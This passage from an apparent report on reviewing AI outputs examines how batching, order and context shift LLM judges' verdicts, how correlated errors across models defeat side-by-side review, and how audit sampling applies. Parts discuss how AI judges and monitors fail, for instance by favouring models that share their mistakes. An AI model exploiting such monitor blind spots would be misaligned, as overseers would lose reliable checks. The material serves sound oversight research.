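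These results are compatible with those of Xie and Alanwar, because Pipal and colleagues shuffled the tweets only once and measured accuracy rather than changes in individual verdicts. If a model answers a yes-or-no question with 88% accuracy when given items one at a time and 87% when given them in batches, the two sets of verdicts could differ on anywhere from 1% to 25% of items. Those differences may not matter to a researcher who wants to know what share of tweets support a policy, since changes in both directions cancel out, but they do matter to people whose comments a platform removes.

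*BatchEval* (2024), an older experiment, found that scoring texts in batches improved agreement with human ratings. Yuan, Feng and colleagues had GPT-4 score texts such as chatbot replies and stories in batches of ten, repeated this five times with different batches, and averaged the scores. Across four tasks, the scores correlated with human ratings 10.5% better than those of the best earlier methods, at 64% of the cost. The earlier AI-based methods had scored each text alone, 20 times.

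The make-up of the batches affected how closely scores matched human ratings. On chatbot replies, the average correlation was 0.752 when each batch deliberately mixed good and bad replies, and 0.731 when the batches were random. It fell to 0.671 when each batch contained replies of similar quality, below the 0.700 of the best single-review method. Yuan and colleagues found that scores for a whole batch were more likely to be too high or too low when its members were alike. A judge that sees only good replies may mark some of them down because it has no worse ones to compare them with.

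*Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) reports a possible sign of the same tendency. Two models decided which studies belonged in five literature reviews, judging the studies both one at a time and in batches of 20. Batching changed 5.6% to 26.7% of the decisions by Llama 3.3 70B and 1.3% to 14.0% of those by GPT-5-mini. In the four reviews where at most 17% of studies belonged, batching raised the share of studies Llama included by 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points. In the fifth, where 53% belonged, batching lowered it by 25.3 points.

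This would fit a model that tends to include a middling share of every batch. If AI reviewers did the same, they would raise too many false alarms when faults are rare and miss too many faults when most outputs are faulty. The evidence is thin, because only one review had a high share of relevant studies, and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent direction in the others. Telling the models the true share of relevant studies made little difference.

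Hida and colleagues also show that an overall score can rise even when most of the changed decisions become wrong. In one review, batching raised Llama's F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall, from 0.37 to 0.46. Of the 114 decisions that changed, 29 became right and 85 became wrong. The score rose because the 29 were relevant studies that Llama had previously missed. That may be a good trade in a literature search, where people read the included studies again, but it would be a poor one if each wrong inclusion led to a penalty.

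Verdicts can also depend on the order of the batch when all the outputs in it are for the same query. Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, gave models several candidate documents or answers for one query and had them score each one. When untrained models scored answers in ten random orders, the top choice was right in some orders and wrong in others for 65.4% of the queries. In another test, five models trained to score documents had almost the same ranking quality. After a reshuffle, the sets of documents that scored above a cutoff overlapped by 0.84 (where 1 means the same set) for the most stable model and 0.66 for the least stable.

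People seem to be affected less, at least in one setting. The translators studied by Zouhar and colleagues marked a translation down by only about half a point out of 100 when a stronger one was on the screen. That is an average, though, so larger shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

### Several criteria in one prompt

Some papers instead use "batching" to mean having a judge check one output against several criteria in a single prompt. The judge sees only one output, so the results don't show whether reviewers should see outputs together. But the verdict on one criterion might similarly depend on the other criteria.

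*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* compared putting the criteria together in one prompt with using a separate prompt for each. Putting them together made verdicts less accurate in seven of eight settings, judged against the majority vote of three stronger models. Repeated verdicts also agreed less often in seven of the eight. The effect was greatest for Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, which became more likely to say that an answer met a criterion. This shift was larger for criteria in the early or middle part of the list than for those near the end. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less.

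Pipal and colleagues found that models could handle more of this kind of batching. Seven of their eight models lost at most 2.2 points of accuracy when they classified each tweet on ten questions at once instead of one. With 25 questions, the same seven lost up to 6.1 points. The researchers then padded a four-question prompt with background text until it was as long as the 25-question prompt. Accuracy didn't fall, so the number of questions caused the loss rather than the length of the prompt.

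### Context in single review

A person who reviews outputs one at a time still remembers the last verdict, and it may affect the next one. *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) looked for this effect in American asylum judges, loan officers in India and baseball umpires. If the order of cases is random and people judge each on its merits, one decision shouldn't predict the next. In all three groups, a "yes" made another "yes" less likely.

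In a 2015 presentation of the study, the researchers reported that judges granted asylum in about 30% of cases. They then excluded judges who nearly always decided the same way and compared similar cases heard on the same day. A judge was 3.3 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after granting it in the previous case than after denying it, and 5.5 points less likely after two grants in a row than after two denials.

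The loan officers reviewed six past applications per session in random order. When they earned the same for approving a bad loan as a good one, they were about 8 percentage points less likely to approve a loan if they had approved the one before. With pay that rewarded accuracy, the effect almost disappeared for the group as a whole. Officers who spent longer on an application were also less affected. One complication is that every session contained four good loans and two bad ones, so a bad loan was more likely after a good one than after another bad one. But the officers didn't know this, and if they had worked it out, those paid for accuracy should have used it most.

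The umpires provide the best evidence of mistakes, because cameras record where each ball went. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire must call the pitch a strike or a ball. For pitches near the edge of the strike zone, umpires were 3.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike if they had just called one. For obvious pitches, the difference was only 0.2 percentage points. As with the AI judges, context had the most influence when the case was unclear.

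Chen, Moskowitz and Shue attribute the pattern to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of the same result is due to end. Another possible cause is contrast, in which an excellent case makes the next one look worse. To test for contrast, they checked whether the quality of the previous case mattered after accounting for the previous decision. It made little difference, but they accept that they can't completely rule out contrast. Whatever the cause, people tended to break runs of the same verdict, whereas the language model used by Gadetsky and colleagues tended to continue them.

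Other kinds of context may have no effect. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check ten figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each person saw one figure at a time, next to the table it came from. The first three figures were all correct for half of the people and all wrong for the other half. Everyone then checked the same seven figures, four of which were wrong, in random order.

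The first three figures made no meaningful difference to how well people checked the other seven. People had the source in front of them, which may have helped them judge each figure on its own. The experiment doesn't contradict the findings about judges and umpires, because it measured average performance over those seven figures. If people had become less likely to flag a figure just after flagging another, the averages might not have shown it.

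Other conditions of single review did matter. Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they flagged an error. They flagged fewer figures, so they missed more errors and raised fewer false alarms. The extra work seems to have raised their threshold for flagging. Participants with a more negative view of AI flagged more figures, so they raised more false alarms but were more accurate overall. The type of error made the largest difference. Participants caught 82% of figures with misspelled digits, but only 31% of those that broke the rules for what to count.

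An AI judge that gets a new prompt for each item doesn't see its earlier verdicts, but its verdicts can still depend on how its instructions are worded. In Xie and Alanwar's main experiment, rewording the instructions changed 3.1% to 8.3% of single verdicts on comments and answers.

The verdict on an item judged alone isn't necessarily right either. The researchers compared each item's single verdict with its majority verdict across fifteen random batches. Where the two differed, the majority verdict matched the human label more often in four of the ten combinations of model and task. The main reason to judge items alone is therefore that other items can't affect the result, and greater accuracy is a much weaker reason.

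### Comparing the remedies

The easiest remedy for order effects is to shuffle the items once. No group of outputs then always comes last, so the effects are spread by chance, but individual verdicts are no more stable. Keeping the order fixed is worse in one respect, because repeated reviews will then tend to produce the same verdicts and make them seem more reliable than they are.

Repeating the review in several orders and taking the majority verdict removes part of the effect. Xie and Alanwar compared the verdicts from two sets of batches before and after voting. Voting over five orders of each batch left 60% to 69% of the differences, and voting over nine left 52% to 60%. The gain is limited because a majority vote discards how close each score was to the threshold, and because every vote on an item comes from a batch with the same members, so the effect of membership remains.

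Voting over different batches also averages out the effect of which outputs are reviewed together, but it can't remove a bias common to all batches. Verdicts from one batch differed from those given when outputs were reviewed one at a time on 16.0% of items on average. Using the majority verdict from fifteen batches took fifteen times the work and lowered this to 12.6%, a reduction of about a fifth.

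Reviewers judge the first item with nothing before it, and returning to earlier items can correct for this. In *BatchEval*, GPT-4 did better when it analysed all ten texts before scoring any than when it analysed and scored them in turn (0.752 compared with 0.728). The scores still depend on which texts share the batch. Zouhar and colleagues let their translators go back and change earlier marks, but didn't test whether this made the verdicts less dependent on order.

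Reviewers can place anchors, outputs of known quality, in every batch to detect when they were too strict or too lenient. If an anchor worth 6 points gets 7.5, the reviewer could lower the other scores in that batch by 1.5. This assumes that the batch shifted every score equally, and a related test suggests that it often doesn't. When Xie and Alanwar adjusted the threshold so that batch review produced as many positive verdicts as single review, the disagreement fell only from 12.6% to 10.4%. They made one adjustment for each full set of 80 batches, so anchors in each batch might work somewhat better.

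A developer can also train a model to depend less on order. Frohmann and colleagues showed a model the same candidates in two orders and penalised it for differences between the two sets of scores. They also rewarded it for matching a reference score, because without that reward the model learned to give scores that were consistent but unrelated to quality. After training with both, one pass by the model gave more stable selections than averaging ten passes by the untrained one, though order still had some effect. None of the prompt changes they tried without training made decisions measurably more stable.

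Smaller batches help little. Even with five items in a prompt instead of 25, 9% to 16% of decisions on comments and answers differed from those made in single review. Xie and Alanwar therefore recommend judging ambiguous items one at a time. They advise organisations that use batches to report how many verdicts differ between batched and single review, and how many differ between two random sets of batches. Neither figure requires gold labels.

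Single review needn't cost much more, because many providers store instructions that stay the same and charge less for reusing them. If instructions take S tokens (the fragments of text that models process) and each item takes L, the charge for reading one item is

S + L alone

S/k + L in a batch of k

cS + L alone with stored instructions

where c is the price of stored text as a fraction of the normal price. With 2,000 tokens of instructions, 100 per item, batches of 25 and c at 0.1, these come to 2,100, 180 and 300 tokens. Single review with stored instructions costs two-thirds more than batching in this example, but only a seventh as much as ordinary single review.

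A reviewer who judges each output alone misses what a comparison would reveal. For matched batches, the reviewer can use a comparison only to decide what to check, then judge each output against the source. The verdicts on what the reviewer checks then depend on the source rather than the other outputs.

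## Errors that all the outputs share

A reviewer who compares outputs to decide what to check will check the points where they differ. If all the outputs make the same mistake, as in version B of the lease example, the reviewer has no prompt to check it. Side-by-side review therefore works less well when outputs often make the same mistakes.

### What agreement and disagreement prove

If two summaries of a lease give different notice periods for the same tenant, at least one is wrong. Both are wrong if they give 30 and 90 days and the lease requires 60.

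Agreement between summaries doesn't prove that they are right, and its strength as evidence depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose two summaries each give the right period 90% of the time, and every wrong summary says 30 days. If the errors are independent, both summaries are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so a matching figure is right 98.8% of the time (81/82). If the summaries always err together, a matching figure is right only 90% of the time, the same as a figure from one summary. The reviewer can't tell from a match alone which case applies.

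Outputs can differ without contradicting each other. Two summaries can word a clause differently, and two replies to a complaint can offer different remedies that are both acceptable. Even figures can differ harmlessly. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an earlier trial in which programs did the same calculation in a different order and got slightly different results, which made correct programs look faulty. Summaries may also disagree because the source contradicts itself, as when one clause of a lease specifies 30 days and another specifies 60.

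### Detectors that respond to inconsistency

Many tools for detecting hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) treat variation between a model's answers, or uncertainty within one answer, as a sign of error. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, tested what such tools detect. They gave 16 models the same multiple-choice questions several times, with harmless changes to the prompt such as reordering the options. On a medical test, Llama 2 13B Chat's accuracy was about 35% with every version of the prompt, but its answers to about 60% of the questions changed between versions. Ganesh and colleagues call this pattern prompt multiplicity.

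Ganesh and colleagues then compared the average scores that four detectors gave to right and wrong answers, and to stable and unstable ones, on three sets of questions. The scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of 12 comparisons, but between right and wrong answers in only six of 12. They conclude that the detectors pick up consistency rather than correctness.

That is slightly too strong, because chance would rarely produce six significant results out of 12. But none of the six came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common myths, where most of the models' errors were the same in every version of the prompt. The experiment used models from 2021 to 2024 and fairly basic detectors, so newer detectors may do better. However, if a detector uses only a model's own answers and they all contain the same error, it has nothing to compare that error with.

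### A formula for two outputs

Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong. Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the error correlation, which is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if the outputs always err together. Then

P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The term p² is the rate that independent errors would give, and the rest is the excess due to correlation. Dividing the formula by p gives the share of errors that have another error beside them. The remaining errors have a correct output beside them, and their share simplifies to

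(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

The table shows the results when 10% of outputs are wrong.

| Error correlation (ρ) | Both outputs wrong | Errors with a correct output beside them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 7.75% | 22.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Comparing two wrong outputs can also reveal an error if they are wrong in different ways. With ρ at 0.5, when one output is wrong, the other is also wrong 55% of the time. If two wrong outputs match 60% of the time, 33% of all errors appear as agreement and the other 67% as disagreement. The reviewer still has to notice the disagreement and find out which output, if either, is right.

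### Larger batches

If errors are independent, a larger batch will almost always contain a correct output. With four outputs that are each wrong 10% of the time, all four would be wrong once in 10,000 batches. Extra outputs help less when errors are correlated, but the correlation between each pair, ρ, isn't enough to calculate how much less. With three outputs, a 10% error rate and a ρ of 0.5, all three could be wrong anywhere from 1% to 5.5% of the time.

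In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proves this limit in general and shows that it matters in practice. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%, whereas a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be between 3% and 8%.

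Outputs that share an error can also outnumber the correct one. A reviewer who flags the odd one out will then flag the correct output and pass the wrong ones, as in version C of the lease example. *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports that, among 17 models answering questions about images, the best model was right and the majority was wrong on 2.5% of the questions. Five of the models belonged to one family, Qwen2.5-VL, and their shared errors helped outvote the correct answer.

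Choosing more accurate models doesn't always help. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives the example of a biology question about the directions in which nerve cells transport material. A mixed group of models with an average accuracy of 72% answered it correctly, but a group averaging 81% got it wrong because nearly all of its GPT models made the same mistake. This is one hand-picked question, so it shows only that the problem can occur.

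### Several answers from one model

The easiest way to get a matched batch is to give one model the same prompt several times. The model produces each answer separately, but the errors can still be correlated because some questions are harder for it than others.

Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time overall. If it has a 10% chance of error on every question, ρ is 0 and a second answer is as useful as possible. If it always gets the same tenth of the questions wrong, ρ is 1 and a second answer is useless. If it is wrong half the time on a fifth of the questions and never wrong on the rest, ρ is 0.44.

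*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations from 0.53 to 0.97 between repeated answers from the same model. If a model gives the same wrong answer most of the time, collecting more answers only makes the wrong majority look more reliable. Voting across repeated answers works better when the wrong answers differ from one another. If a model gives the right figure 40% of the time and its wrong figures are all different, the right figure will still win the vote.

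An answer from a second model usually adds more than a second answer from the first. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the errors in two rough numerical estimates had a correlation of 0.91 when the estimates came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. These figures describe the size and direction of errors rather than whether an answer is right or wrong, so they can't be used as ρ in the formula above.

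Mistakes in an answer key can also make errors look shared, because every model that answers correctly is marked wrong. The researchers audited their key and found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the questions. Removing those questions changed the models' average errors by only about 5%, so a faulty key was not the main cause.

### Answers from different models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For 71 models answering four-option questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. For 349 models answering another set of questions, mostly with ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company or of similar size matched more often. More accurate models also matched more often, even after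 the researchers adjusted for these factors.

The random baseline assumes that all wrong options are equally plausible. In practice some are much more plausible than others, so even quite different models could choose the same one. This matters for explaining shared errors, but whatever their cause, a reviewer can't detect them by looking for differences between the outputs.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Their measure of similarity corrects for chance agreement, as Cohen's kappa does, but also uses the probability that each model gives to each option. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty doesn't seem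 to explain the trend.

Shared errors can become rarer as models improve, even if errors become more correlated. Suppose the error rate falls from 20% to 5% while ρ, the correlation between the two outputs' errors, rises from 0.3 to 0.6. Both outputs are then wrong 3.1% of the time, down from 8.8%. But when one output is wrong, the other is also wrong 62% of the time, up from 44%. There would be fewer errors overall, but comparing outputs would expose a smaller share of them.

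Newer models share errors too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

The majority vote was less accurate than the best model partly because the group included weak models, the weakest of which was right only 57.7% of the time. The vote did better than 11 of the 15 models. A fairer test of shared error is to compare the vote's accuracy with the accuracy expected if the models' errors were independent. The models were right 74.6% of the time on average, and a majority of 15 independent models with that accuracy would be right about 98% of the time.

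At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, so a reviewer who looked up every disagreement could in principle have done much better than the vote. But on 22 questions, at most three of the 15 models were right, so anyone who treated the minority as the likely mistake would have rejected the correct answer. Manrique and colleagues also found that some of the hardest questions were unfair, because they referred to a document the models didn't have or to a court ruling too recent to be in their training data.

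In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured shared error in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes the researcher already knew. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro describes the models as "a single oracle with noise", and cites earlier research in which the correlation between human forecasters was usually 0.1 to 0.3.

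However, Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and this raises the correlation. If one forecaster gave every event 60% and another gave every event 40%, their errors would be perfectly correlated, because only the outcome would vary. Events that surprise everyone also raise the correlation. The 0.77 is therefore not the ρ in the formula and probably exaggerates how alike the models are. A clearer sign of a shared bias is that all three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

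### A reviewer that makes the same mistake

Even a single wrong output can pass review if the reviewer makes the same mistake. A model that checks an answer by working out the problem itself will approve a wrong answer that matches its own. Kim and colleagues simulated this by using the answers of one model, the judge, as the key for grading other models. The grades were too high for models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company. They were too low for more accurate models, because the judge marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own were wrong.

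Goel and colleagues had nine models mark answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% compared with 41%).

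The study shows a correlation, so some other similarity, such as style, could account for part of the effect. Still, it suggests that the usual precaution of not letting a model judge its own answers isn't enough, because a judge from another company may make the same mistake.

### Programs written independently

Engineers had the same problem long before language models. In the 1970s, some proposed N-version programming, which means writing several versions of a critical program, running them all and using the majority result. The method would be as reliable as promised only if the versions failed independently.

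Knight and Leveson tested this with students at two American universities, who each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system from the same requirements. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other. They accepted 27 programs that passed 200 tests and ran each on a million more. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), AI agents using 23 models wrote programs for the same requirements in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial tests.

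| Over a million tests | 27 programs by students | 48 programs by AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Tests that two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | about 126 | 115 |
| Average failures, one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures, majority of three programs | about 40 | 131 |

In both experiments, programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. On each of two tests, eight of the students' programs failed. About half of the faults affected more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not with rounded numbers. The common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved students from both universities, so a shared teacher wasn't the cause. Many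 AI agents also made the same mistake. To find the smallest circle around three points, their programs used the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

The experiment with students drew strong criticism, mainly from Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and some of his former students. They argued that the programming had been casual and the testing inadequate, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six programs, they had found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance.

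In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were at least as reliable as those in the critics' published studies. They also pointed out that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults doesn't test independence. A NASA team tested independence on 20 programs, written with a method close to the one the critics recommended, and also rejected it. Better testing may not prevent joint failures. In another experiment, extensive testing tended to miss the faults that caused them, perhaps because testers overlook the same things as programmers.

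The critics objected that when most of the programs are wrong, the system produces a wrong result only if their results match. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no usable result has failed anyway. That is true of a system that must act at once, such as a missile system. The objection is stronger for reviewing outputs, because a reviewer who sees several different wrong outputs knows that something needs checking.

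Voting can also be worthwhile when errors aren't independent, as the last two rows of the table show. For the students' programs, the majority of three failed about one-seventeenth as often as a single program, according to figures from Knight and Leveson's reply. For the AI agents' programs, it failed about a third as often. Much of the gain for the agents' programs came from outvoting one program that accounted for more than half of all the failures. Without that program, the average for a single program would have been about 173 failures.

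The programs by AI agents probably gained less because their failures overlapped so closely. Twenty-one programs failed at least once, and of the 210 pairs among them, 121 failed exactly the same tests. In many of these pairs, the two programs came from different agents and were written in different programming languages.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence when failures must be extremely rare, because joint failures would be too infrequent to count in any practical number of tests.

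### Choosing models that differ more

Buying models from several companies seems to do little on its own to reduce shared error. In the data from Kim and colleagues, two models from the same company matched on wrong answers only about 2 to 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, after adjusting for other factors. On the Colombian questions, models gave similar answers mainly if they were similarly accurate, whichever company made them.

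Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better way to predict which models make the same errors. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, then compressed each pair of answers separately and together. Texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. After adjusting for how often each character appeared, they used the result to measure how differently two models write.

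When the same models took ten unrelated tests, the pairs that wrote most alike shared wrong answers more often than the pairs that wrote least alike. They scored 0.167 and 0.086 respectively, on a measure where 0 is the level expected by chance. The pairs that expressed the most similar meanings scored 0.141, about the same as the 0.139 for the least similar pairs.

A company could use this method to choose models before it has any answers to check, but even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would predict. The experiment compared existing models rather than changing one to make it more different, so it doesn't prove that the differences in writing caused the reduction. It also didn't test whether a reviewer would catch more of the models' errors. Adding a different but much weaker model could leave the reviewer with more errors overall.

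### Trusted references and sources

Knight and Leveson could detect failures in the 27 student programs because they had a reference, which they called the gold program. An earlier project had run it on several million tests. An error in all 27 programs would have shown up as a difference from the gold program, unless the gold program had the same error.

For text, experts can write reference answers. In the Colombian study, AI judges compared models' answers to open questions with answers that legal experts had approved. No model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for correctness, although all scored at least 0.73 for relevance. Someone who only compared the models' answers with each other could easily have missed how poor they all were. Human experts who scored a sample without knowing which model wrote each answer ranked the models in nearly the same order as the judges (a correlation above 0.88).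 This supports using references to rank models, but it doesn't show what share of individual errors can be found this way. References also take expert time to write, so they are impractical for most everyday outputs.

The most direct remedy for shared errors in summaries or translations is to check them against the source. A figure that contradicts the lease is wrong even if every summary of the lease gives it. In *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs*, Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared detectors that look for contradictions with the input, detectors that compare several answers, and other kinds. None was best on every dataset. They note that comparing answers relies on the model's confidence being a good guide to whether it is right, which it isn't when the model repeats the same error. Average results across all errors can hide that weakness if most errors vary from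 one answer to the next.

Giving a model source material while it writes can also help. When Ganesh and colleagues supplied passages from Wikipedia, more of the models' answers became reliably correct. But rewording a question sometimes changed which passages were retrieved, so some previously stable errors began to vary. This could help a side-by-side reviewer, since an error that varies may show up as a disagreement between outputs.

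Having the source isn't always enough to catch a shared error. All 27 students worked from the same requirements, and some still misunderstood the geometry in the same way. In the experiment on emissions figures, people who had the source table still missed most of the figures that broke the rules for what to count. If every summary misstates a clause and the reviewer misreads it in the same way, the reviewer will pass them all even after checking the source.

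### Planted errors and written standards

Planting errors can show how many shared errors a reviewer misses. An organisation could put the same wrong notice period into every summary in some batches and into only one summary in others. The difference in how often reviewers catch the error would show how much they rely on disagreement between summaries. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind.

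Planting an error in only one output of each batch would make side-by-side review look more effective than it is, because reviewers could find the error by comparing that output with the correct ones. If testers overlook the same things as programmers, the person planting the errors may also leave out the kinds that everyone misses. Past errors that reached customers would be useful ones to plant.

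Reviewing some outputs one at a time against a written standard keeps the reviewer from being falsely reassured when the outputs agree. Before reading any summary, the reviewer could list from the lease what a good summary must contain, such as 60 days' notice and the duty to repaint. A missing item then counts as a fault even if every summary omits it. Manrique and colleagues used a similar method for 350 of their questions. An AI judge split each expert answer into separate ideas, then checked every model's answer against that list.

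The evidence that single review helps with shared errors is indirect. The used-car experiment showed that visible agreement can lead people to trust too much. Hiding the other outputs should prevent this, but nobody seems to have tested whether reviewers then catch more of these errors. The benefit also depends on the standard reviewers check against, because a list that someone draws up from the outputs, or that a similar model writes without the source, may contain the same mistake.

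## Choosing which outputs to review and how many

People can rarely check every output of a system that produces thousands a day, so someone has to choose which ones to review. Reviewers need a random sample to estimate how often the system goes wrong, and they need outputs that answer the same input if they want to compare them side by side. Auditors have long judged large sets of records from small samples, and most of their methods also apply to AI outputs.

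### What auditors mean by a sample

To an auditor, the population is the whole set of records they want to draw a conclusion about, and the sample is the part they check. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022) requires auditors to give every item in the population a chance of selection. If a company wants to know how often its AI system misstates leases, the population might be the 10,000 summaries the system wrote in November.

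Reviewers have to draw their sample from a population that suits their question. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, an American auditing standard, points out that auditors can't find purchases missing from an account by sampling the purchases recorded in it. Similarly, a company that samples the complaints its AI system passed to a manager won't find the complaints that the system wrongly held back.

Sampling risk is the risk that an auditor who checks a sample will reach a different conclusion than they would by checking everything in the same way. A larger sample reduces it. Nonsampling risk covers everything else that can go wrong, such as the auditor failing to recognise an error they have looked at. GAO's *Statistical Sampling*, a 1992 manual from the audit office of the US Congress, illustrates the difference with a scale that is one pound off. Weighing more people on it gives a more precise average,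 but the average is still wrong by a pound. Similarly, a larger sample of lease summaries won't reveal missing clauses if the reviewer always overlooks them.

Before testing whether staff follow a procedure, the auditor sets a tolerable rate, the highest rate of lapses they would accept. In a PCAOB example, the tolerable rate is 5% and the sample has 60 items. If the auditor finds no lapses, the risk that the true rate exceeds 5% may be acceptably low. If the auditor finds two, that risk may be too high, even though 2 in 60 is only 3.3%. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would contain no lapses 4.6% of the time, but two or fewer 42% of the time.

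Auditors also have to project the errors they find in a sample onto the population. In another PCAOB example, an auditor checks 50 of 1,000 items and finds overstatements of $3,000. The sample is a twentieth of the population, so the projected overstatement is $60,000. Likewise, two wrong notice periods in a random sample of 100 summaries suggest about 200 in all 10,000.

An auditor can't easily skip this step by calling an error a one-off. IAASA defines an anomaly as an error that is demonstrably not representative of errors in the population, and expects anomalies to be extremely rare. To treat an error as an anomaly, the auditor has to do extra checks to become highly certain that it doesn't affect the remaining items.

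This is much stricter than the everyday meaning of "anomaly". If only one summary in a random sample of 100 gives the wrong notice period, it is an anomaly in the everyday sense, but it still suggests about 100 wrong summaries in the population. The error might meet the stricter definition if a stain covered the notice clause on that one lease and staff had confirmed that all the other scans were clean. Even then, the auditor would have to consider the error in addition to the projected total, unless someone had corrected it.

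IAASA warns against checking a block of consecutive items, because neighbouring items tend to be alike. Taking items at regular intervals can also produce an unrepresentative sample if the list has a repeating pattern. GAO describes a payroll list on which every 25th employee is a supervisor, so a sample of every 25th name would contain only supervisors or none. A company that sends requests to four AI models in rotation would have the same problem if it reviewed every 20th output, because those outputs would all come from one model.

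### Passing or failing a whole lot

In acceptance sampling, inspectors test a sample from a lot, such as a day's production, to decide whether to accept the whole lot. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from a handbook by NIST, the American standards institute, traces the method's early use to the testing of bullets in the Second World War. Testing every bullet would have left none to ship, but without any testing, bullets might have failed in battle.

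GAO gives the example of 2,500 questionnaires that staff have typed into a computer. The auditors consider an error rate of 1.75% acceptable and 5.8% unacceptable. They accept a 5% risk of rejecting a good batch and a 10% risk of passing a bad one. Using a published table, they check 180 records at random and pass the batch if no more than six contain errors.

This plan works less well when a lot is of middling quality. If 3.5% of the records had errors, twice the acceptable rate, the lot would still pass 56% of the time. NIST stresses that the main purpose of acceptance sampling is to decide whether to accept a lot, not to estimate its quality.

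A company could treat each day's lease summaries as a lot, and hold back any lot that fails until people have checked every summary in it. But GAO warns that the method assumes a continuous stream of similar items, such as ball bearings, from a controlled process. The stated risks describe what happens over many lots and may not hold for a single one. A day's AI outputs fit these assumptions only if the model, the prompt and the kind of document stay much the same.

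### How many outputs it takes to find a fault

Auditors use discovery sampling to find rare but serious problems, such as fraud. They choose a rate that would be intolerable, then check enough items to have a good chance of finding at least one case if the problem is that common.

Suppose a share p of outputs is faulty. A randomly chosen output is sound with probability 1 − p, and n outputs are all sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one fault, this probability has to be 5%:

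(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If 1% of outputs are faulty, n is 298.1, so the reviewer needs 299 outputs.

This assumes that the reviewer recognises every fault. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound* (2009), an industrial standard, has a version for inspectors who miss some. If h is the reviewer's hit rate, the share of outputs that are both faulty and caught is hp, so

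n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − hp)

A reviewer who catches 60% of faults needs 498 outputs instead of 299.

| Share of outputs that are faulty | Outputs needed, reviewer catches all faults | Outputs needed, reviewer catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 998 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 |

The hit rate has to be realistic for rare faults, which people tend to miss more often than common ones. The formula also assumes that the reviewer raises no false alarms, and ASTM recommends its method only when this is true. A reviewer who wrongly flags 10% of sound outputs would flag something in almost any sample of 50, even if the system made no mistakes. A second person could solve this by checking each flagged summary against the lease before anyone counts it as faulty.

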